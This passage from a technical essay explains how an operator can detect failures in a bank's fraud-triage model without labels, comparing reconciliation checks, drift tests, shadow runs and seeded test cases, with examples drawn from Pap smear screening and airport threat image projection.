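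When a patient has a newly discovered high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years. A bank could likewise reread earlier messages from every customer who turns out to be a victim of fraud. This would find misses much faster than a random sample, but it would not give an unbiased miss rate because it covers only customers whose losses came to light. Reviewers would also know that fraud had occurred, which makes the warning signs easier to see.

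Laboratories have also used NeoPath's AutoPap system, which scanned smears and could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review. An advisory panel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected this use in September 1996, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and the company returned with new data from about 31,500 slides. The FDA later approved the system. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that in a study of more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories, AutoPap missed fewer abnormal slides and raised fewer false alarms than the usual practice.

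Under the approval, laboratories could not use AutoPap on slides they had designated as high risk, and the machine had to select at least 15% of the slides it processed for a second manual reading. People still examined at least three-quarters of the slides.

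## What can be watched without labels

An audit needs people to judge items, so it can take weeks to show that a triage model has got worse. Software can check other figures every hour without anyone deciding which items needed the strong path. Each of these checks detects only some failures.

### Counts that should agree

Reconciliation compares the items that leave one stage with the items that arrive at the next. If the triage model assigns 6,700 of the bank's messages to the strong path, the fraud team's software should open 6,700 cases. The monitor reads the item numbers logged at each stage and triggers an alarm if an item hasn't arrived after, say, an hour. If a fault between the stages diverts a tenth of those messages, the software opens only 6,030 cases, and the monitor detects the 670 missing items the same day. The comparison covers every item, so it has no sampling error.

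Matching item numbers is safer than comparing totals, because the totals are still equal if one fault loses 50 messages and another delivers 50 others twice. Comparing orders signed with orders received would probably have revealed the VA's unknown queue on its first day. But reconciliation can't detect a wrong judgement.

A second alarm should sound when expected output is missing. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, a daily analysis job passed its tests and appeared in the system's list of jobs, but nobody had added it to the computer's schedule, so it never ran and left no log in which an error could appear. Wu fixed this with a program that compares the list of jobs with the schedule. At the bank, the fraud team receives about 46 messages every ten minutes on average, so ten minutes without any should trigger an alarm, at least during the day.

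The software must also distinguish a count of zero from a count it could not obtain. Wu changed the assistant's diagnostic tools to record when the operating system denied them access, because the resulting empty output had looked normal.

### The escalated share of each group

The share of all messages that the model escalates changes too little to reveal most losses of recall, but the share within one group can reveal much more. In the earlier example, recall on the bank's 3,000 daily messages in Portuguese falls from 90% to 30%. The model normally escalates about 201 of these messages a day, with a standard deviation of 14. It now escalates 36 fewer, a drop of 2.6 standard deviations. If this lasts a week, the week's total is about seven standard deviations below normal.

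Watching more groups produces more false alarms. If the bank watches 50 groups and investigates every daily drop of 2.6 standard deviations, chance alone will cause an alarm about every four days. It can avoid most of these false alarms by waiting to see whether the drop lasts. The bank also has to choose the groups in advance. Splitting messages by language, for example, would not isolate customers who mention a lost phone signal.

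### Drift tests

A drift test compares recent items with a reference set, such as last month's, and triggers an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. It can use the triage model's scores or features of the messages, such as their length. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, calculates the share of items below each value in both sets and finds the largest gap between the two shares.

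Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise, rotated the images or removed some images of one class, then counted how often each test detected the change. KS tests on the classifier's output scores did best overall. They detected 47% of the changes from 100 images and 79% from 10,000, compared with 36% and 72% for KS tests on the raw pixels. Testing the output scores is convenient for operators, who already have them.

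When the change affected only a tenth of the images, the best method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. Misses affect far less than a tenth of messages. Suppose the bank's model starts giving low scores to 200 more serious messages a day. This changes the share of messages below any score by at most 0.2 percentage points. A KS test comparing two days of 100,000 messages triggers an alarm at about 0.6 points, so it would not detect the change. An ordinary difference between a Monday and a Tuesday could easily trigger it.

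Small pipelines have trouble with false alarms too. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census records that had not drifted. The population stability index (PSI), popular in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and adds up the differences between the bins' shares. With ten bins and an alarm at 0.2, it gave these results:

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
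|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

With 50 records, chance alone gives each feature an average PSI of about 0.18, close to the alarm level. KS tests gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 60, on average, and detected the largest simulated drift on up to 90% of days. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, gave few false alarms but detected almost no drift with its default settings.

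Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows, substantially reduced false alarms. But the detailed results are identical with and without it. Without correction, testing 14 unrelated features at a 5% false-alarm rate each would produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The software had probably already applied the correction, so the comparison doesn't measure its effect.

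### Whether drift means harm

A change in the incoming items does not necessarily make the model worse. In one set of photographs in *Failing Loudly*, the tests correctly detected a change in viewing angle that did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practice, gives the same warning about drift tests in general.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) ran a diagnostic model on 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a hospital group in Ontario. A drift test that used both the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave, with some delay, but the model's average AUC barely changed. An average can hide larger changes in the scores for individual diagnoses, as it did in simulated drifts.

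The test's sensitivity also depended on which patients became more common. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. With samples of 500 images, the test never detected an increase in male patients, and with 4,000 it detected one only at 40%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 images.

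Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated drift from harm more directly. They altered the internal data of two chest X-ray models in six ways that mathematically could not affect any output. A test on the internal data raised an alarm all six times, and a test on the outputs never did. Across 30 kinds of image damage, such as blur and poor contrast, the internal test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%.

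The average change in the models' output probabilities was the best guide to increases in the Brier score, which measures errors in probabilities, but a poor guide to losses of AUC, for which the internal data worked best. Both models fell short of the quality standard that Badea and colleagues had set beforehand, but two other models that met a similar standard gave the same pattern of alarms. No drift test tracked every kind of harm, so an operator who cares about misses cannot assume that a test that tracks another measure will also track recall.

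A drift alarm can still help an operator decide which items to label. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then labelled the images it most confidently identified as new. If the original model did badly on those, the drift was probably harmful. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. After an alarm, the bank's specialists could likewise read the most unfamiliar messages, though a sample picked this way can't give an unbiased miss rate.

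### Estimating recall from the model's own scores

If the triage model's scores are accurate probabilities, they can also be used to estimate its errors. A set-aside message with a score of 0.01 has a 1% chance of being a miss. Adding up the scores of all 93,300 set-aside messages gives the expected number of misses, and adding up the scores of the escalated messages gives the expected number of correct escalations. The bank can estimate recall from these two totals every day and trigger an alarm if the estimate drops.

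The estimate fails when the model is confidently wrong. If the bank escalates everything above 2%, each set-aside message adds at most 0.02 to the total. Another 200 misses would therefore raise the estimate from 200 to at most 204, although the true number would be 400.

Most research on this approach estimates accuracy instead of recall. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that a model's average confidence did not reliably predict its accuracy on new data, but that the change in average confidence between old and new data was informative. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that confidence becomes less reliable when the data change, even if accuracy is partly preserved.

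*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of items above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new items above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy on those items. The paper also shows that no method of this kind can work in general without assumptions about the model or how the data changed. Suppose messages about lost phone signals are mostly harmless in March and mostly fraud in April, but look the same in both months. The model gives them the same scores, so any estimate based only on the messages and scores will be the same for both months, even if the model's accuracy has changed.

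Rare serious items are a further difficulty because models trained mostly on routine items tend to be overconfident about the routine class and underconfident about the rare one. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore correct the confidence for each class separately, which also lets them estimate recall. They report 43% smaller estimation errors than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. They tested mainly on images captured under different conditions, such as on another scanner. A new type of fraud is a different kind of change, and a correction learned from old cases may not apply to it.

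### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the pipeline also sends a sample of items down the other path and compares the results, but the customer sees only the usual reply. LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* describes a version for a language-model gateway. The software copies some live requests to a router under test, and another model compares the two answers without knowing which is which. On the company's own traffic, the router's answer was at least as good as the usual one in 88.1% of 143 comparisons, and the judging cost $1.55. With so few comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be between 82% and 92%.

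Two answers can also be equally bad, so LiteLLM offers an optional 1-to-5 grade for each answer and advises operators to report disagreement separately from correctness. It also warns that a classifier can match an operator's routing labels even when the chosen model doesn't answer well.

To look for misses, the bank could have a larger model read 2,000 set-aside messages a day and count how many it would have escalated. If it makes errors at the same rates as the 1% model judge described earlier, it will flag about 24 messages on a normal day and 28 if misses double. The daily count has a standard deviation of about five messages, so the bank would need about two weeks of counts for the increase to reach three standard deviations.

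If the larger model read every message, the number flagged would rise from about 1,110 to 1,290, and the increase would be clear within a day. But when the strong path is a large model, running it on everything cancels the saving from triage. The comparison also misses errors that both models make.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present D3M, a method that uses disagreement between models. It is meant to raise an alarm when a change in the data makes the deployed model worse, but not when the change is harmless. They tested it on public benchmarks and a large set of hospital data. It could help an operator decide when to run an audit.

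### Customers who write again

Customers whose problem was missed may write a second time, so the bank can count repeat messages. But customers with routine problems write again too. Suppose 2% of them do so within a week, compared with 20% of customers affected by a miss. The bank will get about 1,900 repeat messages from each day's closed cases, of which 40 involve misses. If misses double, it will get 40 more, which is less than one standard deviation. The count is therefore a poor way to detect a rise in misses, but specialists could still find individual misses by reading the repeat messages. After its routing fault, Anthropic concluded that it needed continuous user reports in addition to evaluations and monitoring.

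The bank can also count the messages that the small model returns as too difficult. An increase may mean that the triage model is giving it harder messages than before. If the small model normally returns 300 messages a day and suddenly returns none, the route back is probably broken.

### Test requests on the live route

Anthropic's routing fault affected live requests, but a benchmark run on a correctly configured server could have shown no change. Test requests therefore need to enter the system where customers' requests do. If each new conversation had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching the wrong servers, about 375 test conversations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that was misrouted. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, 18 would have been enough for the same chance. The test should check which server answered, because a misrouted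 request can still get a good answer.

The operator can apply the same idea to the triage model's judgement by placing seeded cases, which are test items with a known correct route, in the live stream. Suppose the bank adds 100 invented urgent messages a day. If recall on them is 90%, the pipeline should escalate about 90, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 3. If recall falls to 80%, it will escalate about 80, a drop of 3.3 standard deviations.

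If the bank set the alarm at 19 or more missed seeds, chance would cause a false alarm less than twice a year. The alarm would detect the fall on the first day 64% of the time and within two days 87% of the time. A random audit needs thousands of labels to detect the same change because nearly every item it checks is routine, whereas every seed needed the strong path.

Handling the 90 escalated seeds like real cases would take specialists about seven and a half hours a day. The bank could instead remove each seed once the fraud team's software has opened a case for it. The text given to the triage model must not identify the message as a test. The bank must also keep the seeds out of its training data, or the next model may learn to recognise them.

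### Threat image projection

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious, and the software records whether they found the threat. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* described an American system with nearly 2,400 images. If a screener missed one, the system stopped the conveyor belt and prompted the screener to search the bag.

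Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to compare screeners. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of chance. If a test has reliability r, making it k times as long should give

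k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

About 100 images per screener (93 in the first six months) gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. But a low score can have consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining. A reliability of 0.9 would have taken 357 images in the first six months, and screeners saw about 345 every six months on average. A bank that wanted to compare several triage models on different samples of seeds would have a similar problem.

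The tests also became less informative over time. The average screener found more of the images each year, and scores bunched together near the top. By the last six months, it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images, at least a tenth of which the airport replaced each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score nears 90%.

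Easy seeds would weaken the bank's alarm too. Suppose half of its 100 seeds are so obvious that the model always escalates them. If recall on the other half falls from 90% to 80%, the drop is 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 if all 100 seeds were as hard as that half.

To check whether TIP scores reflect real performance, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had almost one and a half times the odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the TIP images. A bank should likewise use its seeded recall to detect change, not to estimate recall on real messages.

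Some TIP images also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners can score well by spotting such flaws without getting better at finding weapons. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger recommended a large library of images that represent the items screeners need to find.

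Messages that specialists have already handled would make poor seeds for the bank, because the model can recognise most of them. Misses found through audits and complaints, with the names, amounts and wording changed, would be better, but they would still represent only known kinds of miss. If three of the 100 daily seeds are in Portuguese and recall on Portuguese messages falls from 90% to 30%, the pipeline misses about two more seeds a day, too few to stand out. With 20 Portuguese seeds a day, the number escalated would fall from 18 to six, and the bank would see the drop on the first day.

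### The monitors compared

The table applies the monitors to three failures at the bank. In the first, the router stops escalating. In the second, misses double from 200 to 400 a day, spread evenly across all kinds of message. In the third, recall on Portuguese messages falls to 30%, which adds 36 misses a day, and the model gives the missed messages scores near zero.

| Monitor | No escalation | Misses double evenly | Portuguese messages missed |
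|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Only if the cause is a plumbing fault | No | No |
| Missing-output alarm | Yes, in minutes | No | No |
| Escalated share, all messages | Yes, within an hour | Weak signal | No |
| Escalated share by language | Yes, within an hour | Weak signal | Yes, within about a week |
| Drift test on scores | Only if the scores changed | No | No |
| Recall estimated from scores | Yes, in a day | No | No |
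| Shadow run on 2,000 set-aside messages a day | Yes, in a day | Yes, in about two weeks | No |
| Repeat messages | Yes, after about a week | Weak signal | No |
| 100 seeded cases a day | Yes, within hours | Usually within two days | Only with enough Portuguese seeds |

The results in the middle column depend on the seeds being about as hard as real serious messages and on the mix of messages staying stable. The two monitors that can work in the last column do so only because somebody thought to watch Portuguese messages separately. Neither would help with a new type of fraud that nobody had listed. At 200 such cases a day, the shadow run might still show them in about two weeks, but only if the larger model recognised the fraud. A random audit would include some of these cases however either model classified them.

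### Testing the monitors

A monitor that has never raised an alarm may be working or broken. Wu tests each new check by causing the fault it should detect, confirming that it raises the alarm, and then undoing the fault. This is how Wu found the checks that had run empty for months, as well as others that could never fail because they searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

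Wu later deliberately introduced 16 faults into the whole system, ten that repeated known incidents and six that tested suspected gaps. The system detected all 16 only after the six new faults had led to additional checks.

The bank can run most of these tests without affecting customers. It can replay last month's log with an extra 200 serious messages marked as set aside each day, and measure how long each alarm takes to go off. It can remove most of the Portuguese escalations from the log to test the alarm for that group. It can rename the fraud team's queue in a copy of the pipeline and check that reconciliation finds the missing messages. It should also stop the program that sends the seeds, because a monitor that looks only for missed seeds will find none on a day when no seeds were sent.

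Each test should continue until the alert reaches a person. During a nine-hour outage of the assistant's message gateway, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked the first, even on its emergency channel. The second wrote a warning in a log but alerted nobody, and the third, a restart program, reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu now requires gateway alerts to use a route that does not depend on the gateway.
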